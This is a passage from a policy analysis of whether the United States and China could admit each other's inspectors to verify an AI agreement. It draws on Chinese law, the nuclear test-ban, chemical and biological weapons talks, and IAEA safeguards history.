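- If both freeze their stocks of chips, China keeps its disadvantage in hardware.
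- If both wait 90 days before using a new model in research, the two waits do nothing by themselves to close the gap.

A ceiling therefore answers the objection much better than a freeze. China also arguably has more reason than the United States to want a slowdown. If AI systems start to automate research, a lead of a few months could grow quickly, and China has no way of slowing American companies by itself. An agreement could slow them, but Beijing would have to send its own inspectors to California to check that they had slowed down, and Washington would ask for the same access in return. This argument depends on Beijing believing that such an acceleration is possible. China's safety framework at least treats self-improving AI as a risk.

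### Distrust of a government that controls the chips

To describe how things look from Beijing, Castillo and Chan quote a question from Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute. If Washington wants Beijing's help on safety while restricting its access to the most advanced computing, Lee asked, "What exactly does that cooperation look like?" China's commerce ministry was blunter in September, when it accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

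Chip inspections would give Beijing specific reasons for this distrust. If it declared the chips that smugglers have brought into China, their serial numbers could lead American investigators to the resellers, but leaving them out would make its first declaration false. Inspectors in Chinese chip factories would also learn how many working processors each factory produced, which would show Washington where new export controls would hurt most.

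Rules that the US Commerce Department issued in January 2026 require certain chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University reports that the requirement has heightened Chinese fears of tampering and back doors, and argues that accepting such terms could amount to recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. The same fears would apply to verification equipment built into Nvidia chips. A system that worked only on American hardware would also miss a large share of China's AI chips, because Chinese designs made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments in the country in 2025.

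An agreement could include an amnesty for chips that either side declares, and forbid both governments from using inspection data to enforce export controls. The amnesty would be fairly easy to check because prosecutions are public, but the ban would be harder to check because Washington could say it had learned about a Chinese factory some other way. Jointly built network taps would reduce the dependence on American chips. A later US president could still leave the deal. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments.

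*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions, lists Chinese objections to the chip controls among the concerns that could keep China out of an international inspection agency. It describes an agency of American allies as more likely. Such an agency might be useful to its members, but it could not inform the US government about AI development in China.

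### What Chinese law forbids

A Chinese company that simply opened its files to American inspectors today could break several laws, and so could the employees who answered questions.

| Law | Provision | Problem for an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law (2021) | Article 36: nobody in China may give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval | The company would need permission before handing over logs or code |
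| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | Article 4: espionage can involve documents and data "related to national security and interests", even if they are not state secrets | Staff could not be sure which answers were safe |
| State Secrets Law (revised 2024) | Article 13: secrets can concern defence, the economy, or science and technology. Article 36: agencies must protect data that become secret when combined | A national chip register might be secret even if each entry was public |

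Article 36 of the Data Security Law may not cover treaty inspectors, because an inspectorate is not obviously a judicial or law enforcement body. Few company lawyers would want to test this, since Article 48 allows fines of up to 5 million yuan and the loss of business licences in serious cases.

These laws are an obstacle to improvised visits, but a treaty could remove much of that obstacle if China's leaders wanted an agreement. Article 36 requires the authorities to handle foreign requests according to China's treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passed all three laws, also ratifies treaties that conflict with existing law, and it could write the necessary exceptions at the same time. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking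 a treaty.

China's Constitution does not give treaties general priority over statutes, and under Article 31 of the 2023 Foreign Relations Law, carrying out a treaty must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. Officials could invoke that clause to block an inspection. An informal understanding like those Trump and Xi have reached so far would protect auditors even less, because it would not change Chinese law.

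Inspections could also put staff at legal risk. A treaty could give inspectors immunity and authorise employees to answer questions within an agreed scope, but an engineer who volunteered something outside that scope, such as the address of a secret data centre, could still face an espionage charge. MIRI's draft relies on such whistleblowers to find hidden sites. A treaty would therefore need to protect people who reported violations to the inspectors, and the host's security services would have to honour that protection.

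### What China wanted in the test-ban talks

The negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, held in Geneva from 1994 to 1996, show China's approach to inspectors most clearly. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for signs of them, and a member that suspects a test can request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres.

Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty disagreed about how easy it should be to start an on-site inspection. The United States wanted quick inspections with a low threshold for approval. China regarded inspections as a last resort and wanted them to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council. The chairman's draft of June 1996 required a simple majority, which China would not accept. In August, the two countries settled on 30 votes, the number now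 in Article IV, paragraph 46.

The 30-vote threshold is halfway between a simple majority of 26 and China's preferred two-thirds majority of 34. Because only votes in favour count, 22 members can block an inspection by voting no or abstaining. Under a two-thirds rule, 18 could have done so. The threshold is higher than Beijing's opponents wanted, but it leaves Beijing far short of a veto.

China also resisted inspection requests based on national technical means, which are a country's own monitoring systems. It argued that only a few countries had advanced systems, and that they could use the results selectively or as a cover for spying. China conceded more on this point. Paragraph 37 allows a request to rest on data from the international network, technical information from a country's own systems, or both. But the country must have obtained its information in a way consistent with international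 law, and paragraph 5 also requires respect for sovereignty. This wording leaves little room for requests based on reports from human spies.

The talks are also relevant to the fear of second place. China kept testing during the negotiations and carried out its last test on 29 July 1996, less than two months before it signed the treaty. By then it had conducted 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. It was willing to accept a freeze while far behind, once it had finished the tests it considered necessary. The AI equivalent might be a ceiling that Chinese companies had already reached or were about to reach.

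MIRI's draft treaty cites Article IV of the test ban treaty as a precedent for protecting national technical means from interference. The precedent is slightly awkward, because China spent the test ban negotiations trying to limit the use of evidence gathered by those means. The dispute would probably be sharper over AI. The test ban has a shared network of sensors whose data belong to no single country, but nothing comparable exists for data centres, so a request to inspect a hidden one would often rely on evidence from American satellites or spies.

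The voting rule would also be hard to copy. If the United States and China are the only voting members, either one can start an inspection alone or both must agree. An intermediate threshold, like the 1996 compromise, would require other countries on the council. That would suit Beijing, which prefers the UN, better than it would suit Washington.

The test-ban treaty's timetable may also be too slow for AI inspections. Its council has 96 hours to decide on an inspection request, and inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. An underground explosion can leave radioactive gases and disturbed ground for weeks, but a company can delete a training log in minutes. The treaty has never entered into force, so nobody knows how often 30 governments would vote to inspect a nuclear power.

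### What Chinese scholars would verify

Some Chinese scholars want more work on checking AI than their government has publicly proposed. In a June collection from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, supports joint discussions on safety testing, better communication about major incidents, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber operations. Xiao's list does not include inspectors.

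Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same centre, thinks that the two countries could agree on ways to grade and assess AI risks, including loss of control, but that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for mutual transparency in the near term. On military questions, Sun recommends that they build on principles already agreed before attempting substantive dialogue or technical cooperation. An inspection agreement that followed this advice would start with civilian models and leave out the military sites that most worry the other side.

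In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues for verification that makes deception harder and more costly, so that trust does not depend on unproven goodwill. But Dong wants independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. Whole-lab inspection would fail that requirement, while the zero-knowledge proofs that Liang and colleagues are developing would come much closer to meeting it. Dong also thinks that arms-control inspections offer only limited guidance for AI.

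## Why would Washington and American companies object to Chinese auditors?

China is unlikely to admit American inspectors to its AI laboratories unless Chinese inspectors can enter American ones. AI Frontiers based its plan for whole-lab inspection on such an exchange, with broad access for both countries' inspectors. Yuyuan Tantian has likewise demanded that American companies face the same audit rules as Chinese ones. An American president who asked Beijing for access would therefore have to justify to Congress letting Chinese officials read the code of companies such as Anthropic.

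### What American officials and companies have said

No senior official, member of Congress or head of a frontier AI company appears to have said publicly in 2025 or 2026 whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in American laboratories, though someone may have done so in a little-noticed hearing or interview. Their statements on related questions mostly suggest they would object.

Kratsios's rejection of any "globalist scheme of control" would cover a UN inspectorate, though perhaps not a direct exchange of inspection teams. Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That objection could extend to any inspection agreement, since China would write half the rules. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive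 Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, urge Washington to help shape multilateral rules instead of avoiding them as a restriction on its sovereignty. But their main aim is to stop Chinese standards from spreading, which does little to support admitting Chinese officials.

Opinion in Congress on talking to China does not divide neatly by party. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, told Semafor that he was not opposed to a dialogue on AI but wanted to know the details. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported talks about "parameters". Neither was discussing inspectors. When Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill in April with two Chinese scientists, who appeared by video, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Stationing a Chinese official at OpenAI would provoke a much angrier reaction.

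Companies have helped create this mood. According to Transformer, OpenAI's comments on the administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Companies that have invoked China to win contracts and fend off regulation would find it awkward to welcome Chinese inspectors.

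Chinese auditors would also pose a security problem for American AI companies. Lohn (2026) testified to the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that American AI developers are often "relative upstarts" with little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage. Defence contractors have decades of practice at keeping visitors away from things they must not see, but most AI companies would have to learn this during the audits.

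### Could a treaty get through the Senate?

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends international inspectors into private chemical plants as well as military sites. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, the Senate approved it on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed.

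That treaty had advantages an AI agreement would lack. Presidents of both parties had negotiated it, and Congress had already ordered the destruction of America's own chemical weapons. The convention also restricts trade with countries that stay out. In the Congressional Record (1997), one senator put the possible loss to American chemical manufacturers at $600 million in sales. The large manufacturers supported ratification, although Senator James Inhofe said that most of some 8,000 other companies opposed it. AI companies would lose no sales if the United States refused to sign an AI treaty, unless that treaty also penalised outsiders.

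The Senate also took almost three and a half years to vote on the convention, which Clinton submitted in November 1993, and held 17 hearings first. An AI treaty could face the same delay while better methods keep cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If so, by the time the treaty took effect, its ceiling on training computing would allow models that would have needed about 40 times that amount when negotiators set the ceiling.

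A president who wanted to act quickly could use an executive agreement, which needs either no vote or only a simple majority in both houses. The Senate tried to discourage this in 1997 by declaring that it would consider agreements limiting American "armed forces or armaments" in a militarily significant way only as treaties. Lawyers could argue about whether a commercial language model is an armament, but opponents would certainly say it is. An agreement that the president made alone would also give inspectors no new power over a company that refused to let them in, and the next president could easily cancel it.

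### What happens if a company refuses?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that even federal workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner turns them away. The court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it counted only four: liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards.

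During the 1997 debate on the Chemical Weapons Convention, a senator warned that international groups would enter companies that had nothing to do with chemical weapons and "get their trade secrets". The Senate made its approval conditional on a warrant requirement, which Congress wrote into the 1998 law implementing the convention, now part of *Title 22* of the U.S. Code. The government must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the next step depends on the type of inspection.

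For a routine visit to a declared plant, the government needs an administrative warrant. It has to show a judge that the plant is subject to inspection and that the inspectorate chose it under the convention's procedures, but it doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing. This system would suit visits to declared data centres quite well.

A challenge inspection is harder to enforce. Any member of the convention can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. If the owner of an American site refuses, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The government must also give the judge the evidence or reasons supplied by the country that requested the inspection.

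Suppose Beijing believes that a warehouse in Texas hides 1,000 undeclared chips. The tip probably came from an informant or a hacked email account. Beijing would have to pass its evidence to the American government, which might itself be hiding the chips. Beijing might send only a vague summary to protect its source, and a judge might then find no probable cause for a search. Congress would also have to make undeclared clusters illegal in advance, because otherwise the evidence would not point to a crime.

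The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex requires the host to allow as much access as its constitution permits and, where it can't give full access, to find another way to resolve the compliance concern. It also allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site, which leaves time to ask a judge for a warrant. MIRI's draft AI treaty allows 24 hours, which might be enough for an American warrant application but would not be enough for a serious legal challenge.

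Consent would avoid most of these problems. Washington could make consent to audits a condition of a government contract or a licence to run large training jobs, although courts might object if the condition amounted to giving up a constitutional right. The condition would not reach the owner of a secret cluster, who would be operating without a licence.

### The exemptions Congress wrote for itself

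The 1998 law went well beyond what the Constitution requires. Several of its rules would cause more trouble in an AI agreement than they have in chemical inspections.

| American rule for chemical inspections | Effect of the same rule in an AI agreement |
|---|---|
| The president may refuse an inspection that may threaten national security | Either leader could keep inspectors out of a suspected secret site |
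| No sample may go to a laboratory abroad | Training records could not go to a checking centre in a third country |
| Inspections exclude research and personnel data unless the convention requires them | Inspectors could lose the evidence of who, or what, is running experiments |
| An FBI agent accompanies each team | Engineers would have an American official listening as they answered questions |
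| The president may object to any individual inspector, and no court can review the decision | Washington could reject the candidates who know most about frontier training |

The first two rules drew the sharpest criticism. Amy Smithson, an arms control specialist, attacked them in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998), while the law was still before Congress. She argued that a presidential right of refusal directly contradicted the American promise to accept challenge inspections at any time and place, and that other countries would copy the loophole and use it against American requests. The rule on samples mattered less, because inspectors bring their own equipment and seldom need an outside laboratory, but outside analysis might settle a disputed case.

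Nobody knows how much damage the right of refusal would do, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The danger is clearer in a treaty between only two countries, because Beijing would write the same exemption into its own law, and each government could then refuse access to the sites the other most wanted to visit.

The exclusion of research data matters more for AI than it did for chemicals. An inspector can establish that a plant isn't making nerve gas without reading its plans for new products, but checking a ban on autonomous AI research requires access to research data. The U.S. Code lets the Chemical Weapons Convention override this exclusion. An AI treaty could do the same if it listed the records that inspectors must see, though the list would also show senators exactly which secrets the treaty would expose.

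### Trade secrets and export controls

In the chemical debate, supporters of the convention had a good answer to concerns about trade secrets. A speech in the Congressional Record (1997) explained that companies could cover equipment, remove papers, and limit how many inspectors saw an area and for how long. Employees did not have to answer questions unrelated to compliance.

The Senate added a financial penalty (Congressional Record, 1997). If an inspector leaked an American company's secrets and caused it a loss, the inspectorate's director-general had 270 days to waive the inspector's immunity from prosecution. Otherwise, the United States would withhold half of its annual contribution until the matter was resolved. Since the Senate had also capped that contribution at $25 million, the penalty could not exceed $12.5 million a year at first. That is a weak deterrent if the secret is a training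 method that saves a rival a year of work. And because a Chinese inspector would work for Beijing, Beijing would have to hand over its own official for trial in an American court.

A company could try to recover its losses from Washington instead. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses one. Congress could set up a fund for such claims, but a company would have difficulty proving that a Chinese competitor improved because of an inspection and not through spying or its own research.

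Export controls are a separate obstacle, even if the company consents. Under the Commerce Department's "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Technical information about advanced chips is the clearest problem, since Washington has spent years trying to keep it from China. It is less clear how much of a laboratory's training code the controls cover, and the department revises its lists often. An engineer who answered an inspector's question without a licence or an exemption could break the law.

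The government could license the whole inspection team, but this would be politically awkward. The U.S. Senate (1997) required the president to certify that nothing in the Chemical Weapons Convention obliged the United States to weaken its export controls. A similar condition on an AI treaty might be impossible to satisfy, because Chinese inspectors could not do their job unless Washington relaxed those controls for them. They would need a much smaller exemption to count racks and read serial numbers than to read code.

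### Can Washington choose which foreigners to admit?

The committee's version of the 1997 resolution would have barred every inspector from a country that sponsored terrorism or had broken American non-proliferation law in the previous five years. This condition might have applied to China, though it did not name it. In another speech published by GovInfo, a senator complained of reports that China was selling chemical weapons components to Iran. A separate condition would have kept the United States out of the convention until China and other named countries had all joined.

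An opponent of the ban on inspectors called it a "meat ax approach" and said other countries would almost certainly respond by refusing American inspectors. The United States would then lose one of its main reasons for joining. The convention already let Washington reject individual inspectors. The final resolution contained 28 of the 33 proposed conditions and left out both the ban and the clause about China.

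The compromise worked because the chemical inspectorate recruits from many countries. Washington could reject one inspector and receive another from Canada or Japan. If each party to an AI agreement supplied the other's inspectors, every inspector sent to the United States would be Chinese. Washington could reasonably reject a few suspected spies, but rejecting most candidates would end the inspections, and Beijing could respond by rejecting Americans. A mixed inspectorate would give both governments more room to refuse people, but it would require the international body that Kratsios has warned against.

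Another dropped condition would have required the president to certify that the convention was "effectively verifiable". American intelligence agencies would have needed high confidence that they could detect one metric ton of chemical agent within a year. The Senate ratified without this certification, even though its resolution referred to the agencies' "low level of confidence" in their ability to monitor compliance. Senators evidently accepted imperfect verification for a weapon they no longer wanted. They would probably want stronger verification before limiting a technology in which most of them want the United States to lead.

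### Why the United States rejected biological inspections in 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Diplomats began negotiating a protocol to strengthen it in 1995, and by 1998 they were considering modelling it on the measures in the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The 2001 draft would have required countries to declare certain laboratories, including those working on defence against biological attack. International teams would have visited some of these laboratories and investigated suspected violations.

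On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the conference in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft and that no changes to its approach would fix it. The Bush administration argued that the protocol would not catch or deter countries that were making weapons, because the same equipment and microbes can be used for medicine or for weapons. It also feared that the visits would put biodefence work and companies' confidential information at risk, and that the protocol would undermine export controls.

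Supporters of the protocol, including many European governments, replied that it was meant to make cheating riskier, not to prove compliance. Governments would have made declarations that they could be caught falsifying, and hosts would have controlled what visitors saw. Critics of the American position also pointed out that Washington had dismissed the visits as too weak after its own negotiators had pushed to weaken them. That September, the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, and some critics concluded that the administration had been protecting these projects. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

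The American argument had some force, but addressing one of its two complaints would make the other worse. Tougher inspections would catch more cheats but also expose more secrets, so a government that demands both certainty and privacy can reject any design. It is more useful to compare the cheating a particular inspection would detect with the secrets it would expose.

Some AI inspections do much better on that test than others. Small AI experiments resemble biological research because they fit in an ordinary building, their purpose is hard to tell from the equipment, and the evidence is easy to remove. Mahley's objections would apply to them almost unchanged. Large clusters of chips are closer to chemical plants, because inspectors can find the clusters and count the chips without learning much about how the owner uses them. Washington would therefore have less reason to refuse Chinese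 auditors at data centres than in research offices.

### Do domestic audits make foreign ones easier?

American AI companies are getting used to outside auditors, as long as those auditors are not foreign officials. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September, six companies promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, Reuters reported. Illinois went further in July with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

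Amodei's proposal comes closest to resident inspection. According to Ough (2026), *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, Amodei pledged in September to give a team of outside evaluators desks and access badges at Anthropic and let them see its training and safety procedures. The evaluators could publish their main findings, including what access Anthropic had denied them, and Anthropic could redact secrets but not otherwise control what they published. Ough suggests the plan may last because it could keep legislators away, but notes that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

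These arrangements would help a foreign inspectorate. Companies would have to organise their records for outsiders, decide who may see what, and learn to host people who ask unwelcome questions. The government would learn something about which audit methods work. The arrangements would also partly meet Yuyuan Tantian's demand.

Domestic auditors do much less to address the objections to Chinese inspectors. An American auditor who leaks a secret can face a lawsuit or prison, and does not report to a rival government. A company that consents to an American auditor has not consented to a Chinese one, and showing code to an American citizen raises no export-control problem. Domestic auditors also check different things. They may ask whether a company tested a model for dangerous abilities, but have no reason to look for a secret cluster or verify a limit agreed with China. Companies could even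 argue that domestic audits make foreign inspection unnecessary.

Under one compromise, American auditors would inspect American laboratories and Chinese inspectors would examine the auditors' work. The inspectors could choose some of the questions, watch the auditors run the tests and see the results, but not open the company's files. This would avoid much of the trouble with trade secrets and export controls. But Beijing would have to trust auditors whom American companies hire and pay, under standards that the White House sets. Washington would then have to accept the same arrangement in China, with Chinese auditors vouching for Chinese laboratories.

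## How did states come to accept nuclear inspectors?

Nuclear inspection offers a precedent for letting a country's own auditors do the work while foreign inspectors check it. In the 1960s Euratom, a nuclear body with six West European members, had its own inspectors and did not want outsiders in its plants. Under a 1968 compromise, Euratom kept its inspectors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the UN, could verify their findings. This removed one of the last obstacles to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which almost every country without nuclear weapons now admits IAEA inspectors. An earlier and far more ambitious plan had failed. Most governments agreed to inspection only when they got something in return.

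### The plan that failed in 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and a government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal looked for a way to keep others from building them. The committee judged inspection and policing to be poor means of control, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant. It wanted an international authority to own all the fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can go into a bomb. The authority would also do its own research, because a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains.

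Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan to the UN, added penalties for violators. He also wanted to stop countries from using a Security Council veto to escape them, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its bomb programme, while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working.

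A UN commission approved the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But Moscow would not give up its veto, and the U.S. Department of Energy says the plan was a "dead letter" by early 1947.

The Baruch Plan might have failed even with a fairer timetable. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for Moscow, wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Still, the plan asked the country that was behind to stop first, and a Chinese official could easily see an AI freeze as the same demand.

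### Inspection in exchange for technology

The United States then tried a more limited exchange. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to help other countries use nuclear energy peacefully, and in 1957 the IAEA opened to spread the technology and check that countries did not use it to make weapons. At first, a country that bought a reactor accepted inspectors for that reactor and its fuel, but it could build another and keep them out. India, Israel and Pakistan still have limited agreements like this.

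The NPT, which took effect in 1970, extended inspection to all nuclear material in civilian use. Its main terms form a bargain:

- Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them (Article II) and accept IAEA inspection (Article III).
- All parties may develop peaceful nuclear energy and share in the technology (Article IV).
- All parties promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament (Article VI).

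The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. It does not require them to admit inspectors, and their disarmament pledge has no deadline or provision for inspection.

The countries that would have to host inspectors saw the imbalance at once. A declassified history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which led the negotiations for the United States, describes more than a year of argument about it. France worried that East European inspectors would conduct industrial espionage on Euratom territory. West Germany and other Euratom members feared the same from IAEA inspectors. They also complained that France, as a nuclear power, would escape inspection and gain a commercial advantage. Japan thought the IAEA's existing methods were intrusive enough to endanger its nuclear industry. Many countries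 without nuclear weapons called the arrangement discriminatory.

Moscow made a solution harder. It refused to admit inspectors to its own territory, yet it dismissed Euratom's inspections as allies checking allies.

American diplomats tried to reassure their allies by pointing out that a host could veto individual inspectors. They also asked Britain to join the United States in voluntarily opening civil nuclear plants. President Lyndon Johnson made the American offer public on 2 December 1967. He said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards (the IAEA's term for its inspections and accounting) that it would not accept itself. He offered to open every American nuclear activity, public or private, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". The offer covered more than 80 reactors and left out only six military ones, according to The Press' *Nuclear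 Treaty Appeals* (1967). Officials in Washington called it the first such public offer, but the IAEA had already inspected some American sites. A U.S. Congress hearing record lists a May 1965 letter about the number of those inspections.

The American offer to admit inspectors to power stations in the United States mattered to West Germany and Japan because American reactor builders would share any risk of inspectors learning industrial secrets with their German and Japanese competitors. The inspectors could not catch the United States breaking the NPT by making bombs, because the treaty lets it have them.

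It did not settle the matter by itself. Days later, Italy still rejected every available wording of the inspection article, and West Germany would accept only one. Some senior State Department officials wanted the treaty to recommend inspection rather than require it. The arms control agency insisted on the requirement, partly because influential members of Congress wanted it. In 1967, however, the inspectors were mainly going to other countries, while senators today would be considering Chinese auditors in the United States and might resist them.

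The superpowers agreed on a complete draft of the treaty in January 1968. It accommodated Euratom by letting countries negotiate with the IAEA as a group. The American delegate, Adrian Fisher, said the IAEA should use existing records and inspections as long as it could satisfy itself that no material had gone into weapons. West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 1975, and Japan waited until 1976.

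### How the IAEA checks a country

The agency's 1972 model agreement sets out the inspection routine (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). A government first sets up a national system to account for its nuclear material and declares what it has and where. Inspectors then check the declaration with their own measurements.

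They divide plants into areas small enough to measure everything that enters and leaves. For each area, the amount of "material unaccounted for" is

(opening stock + receipts − removals) − measured closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 195 kg, it should have 505 kg left. If inspectors find only 503 kg, somebody may have stolen 2 kg, the scales may be slightly off, or some uranium may be stuck in the pipes. The IAEA has to judge whether the gap is larger than ordinary measurement error would explain. This is difficult at a big plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the agency treats as roughly enough for a first bomb.

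The agency therefore adds seals and cameras. If a container's seal is unbroken and camera footage shows that nobody has moved it, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again, a principle they call "continuity of knowledge". They also sample at random and concentrate on the material closest to weapons use. The model agreement does this partly with a unit called the effective kilogram, which for enriched uranium is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A hundred kilograms of uranium at 60% enrichment counts as 36 effective kilograms, while the same weight of reactor fuel at 4.5% counts as 0.2.

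Several rules address the fears of the 1960s. The agency may ask only for the information it needs, and must protect industrial secrets. If a government considers a plant's design especially sensitive, it can show inspectors the drawings on its own premises instead of giving them a copy. An AI company could let inspectors read its training code on similar terms, though they could still memorise parts of it.

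A host can also reject an inspector without giving a reason, and the agency must then propose someone else. This right is open to abuse. In 2023 Iran withdrew its approval from several of the most experienced inspectors working there. Under the model agreement, if repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors.

The Board can also find that a country has broken its agreement and report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with North Korea in April 1993. North Korea had declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the agency's chemical analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. It then refused the inspectors' request to visit two suspected waste sites. The inspectors had caught a false declaration, but the Council did not make North Korea open the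 sites, and the country tested a bomb in 2006.

### What the United States and China opened

Johnson's promise became a formal agreement with the IAEA that took effect in 1980. China surprised an IAEA conference in 1985 by offering to open "some of its civilian nuclear installations", and was the last of the five powers to offer any for inspection, according to Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. Its agreement took effect on 18 September 1989, as IAEA's *Acuerdo concertado el 20 de septiembre de 1988* (1989) records. China did not join the NPT until 1992.

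These "voluntary-offer" agreements use much of the same accounting as the ordinary ones, but give the host far more control.

| | Country without nuclear weapons | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is open to inspection? | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Civil sites, except those with direct national security significance | Civil sites that China designates |
| Who chooses the sites? | The agreement covers them all | Washington makes a list and the IAEA picks from it | Beijing makes a list and the IAEA picks from it |
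| Can the host withdraw a site? | No, as long as it holds material under safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Could an inspection reveal a secret bomb programme? | Yes, and that is its purpose | No, since the NPT allows the country to have bombs | No, for the same reason |

The IAEA has little reason to spend money on visits that cannot uncover a violation. The IAEA (2025) told the UN that its staff worked at more than 1,300 facilities worldwide in 2024, but in recent years only about a dozen of the facilities under safeguards have been in the five nuclear powers. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusions about those countries cover only "selected facilities" and allow for material that the host has withdrawn.

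The voluntary offers show that both Washington and Beijing can accept international inspectors on their soil, but they are weak evidence that either would accept inspectors whose findings mattered. An AI agreement structured the same way would let each government choose which data centres its rival's auditors could see, and a government that wanted to cheat would do so in the ones it kept closed.

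### Iraq's secret programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was an NPT member, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. They checked the material Iraq had declared and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers, and they learned that Iraq had secretly been trying to enrich uranium by several methods. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

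The accounts had been accurate for the material they covered, but they left out the secret programme. The IAEA had to start checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Completeness is much harder to check, because inspectors have to look for things nobody has told them about.

In 1997 the agency approved a model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that countries could sign. Under it, a government declares much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the purpose of every building on a nuclear site, uranium mines, exports of certain equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. These details help inspectors spot inconsistencies. For example, if a country buys equipment for which it has declared no use, inspectors can ask what the equipment is for.

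Inspectors also gained wider access. They can normally visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site where they are already working. They can wipe surfaces with cloths and have laboratories test them for traces of uranium or plutonium, which are hard to remove completely.

To make this acceptable, the protocol provides for managed access, which lets a state limit what inspectors see as long as they can still credibly establish that no undeclared nuclear work is going on. Brazil had negotiated something similar under its ordinary agreement in 2004. It had put screens around its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to keep inspectors from seeing their design. After months of talks, the agency accepted an arrangement that kept the machines largely out of sight but let inspectors check the pipes and the uranium going in and out. They could then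 find out how much uranium Brazil was enriching without learning how it built the machines.

A similar arrangement for AI could let auditors see a data centre's job records but not its code. Those records might be enough to measure the size of a training run, but not to check compliance with a ban on research.

The protocol was optional, and many countries took years to accept it. By June 2025 it was in force in 144 states, while another 47 had safeguards agreements but no protocol in force, according to the IAEA (2025). The nuclear powers could choose which of its measures to adopt. China's version, in force since March 2002, mainly covers China's nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

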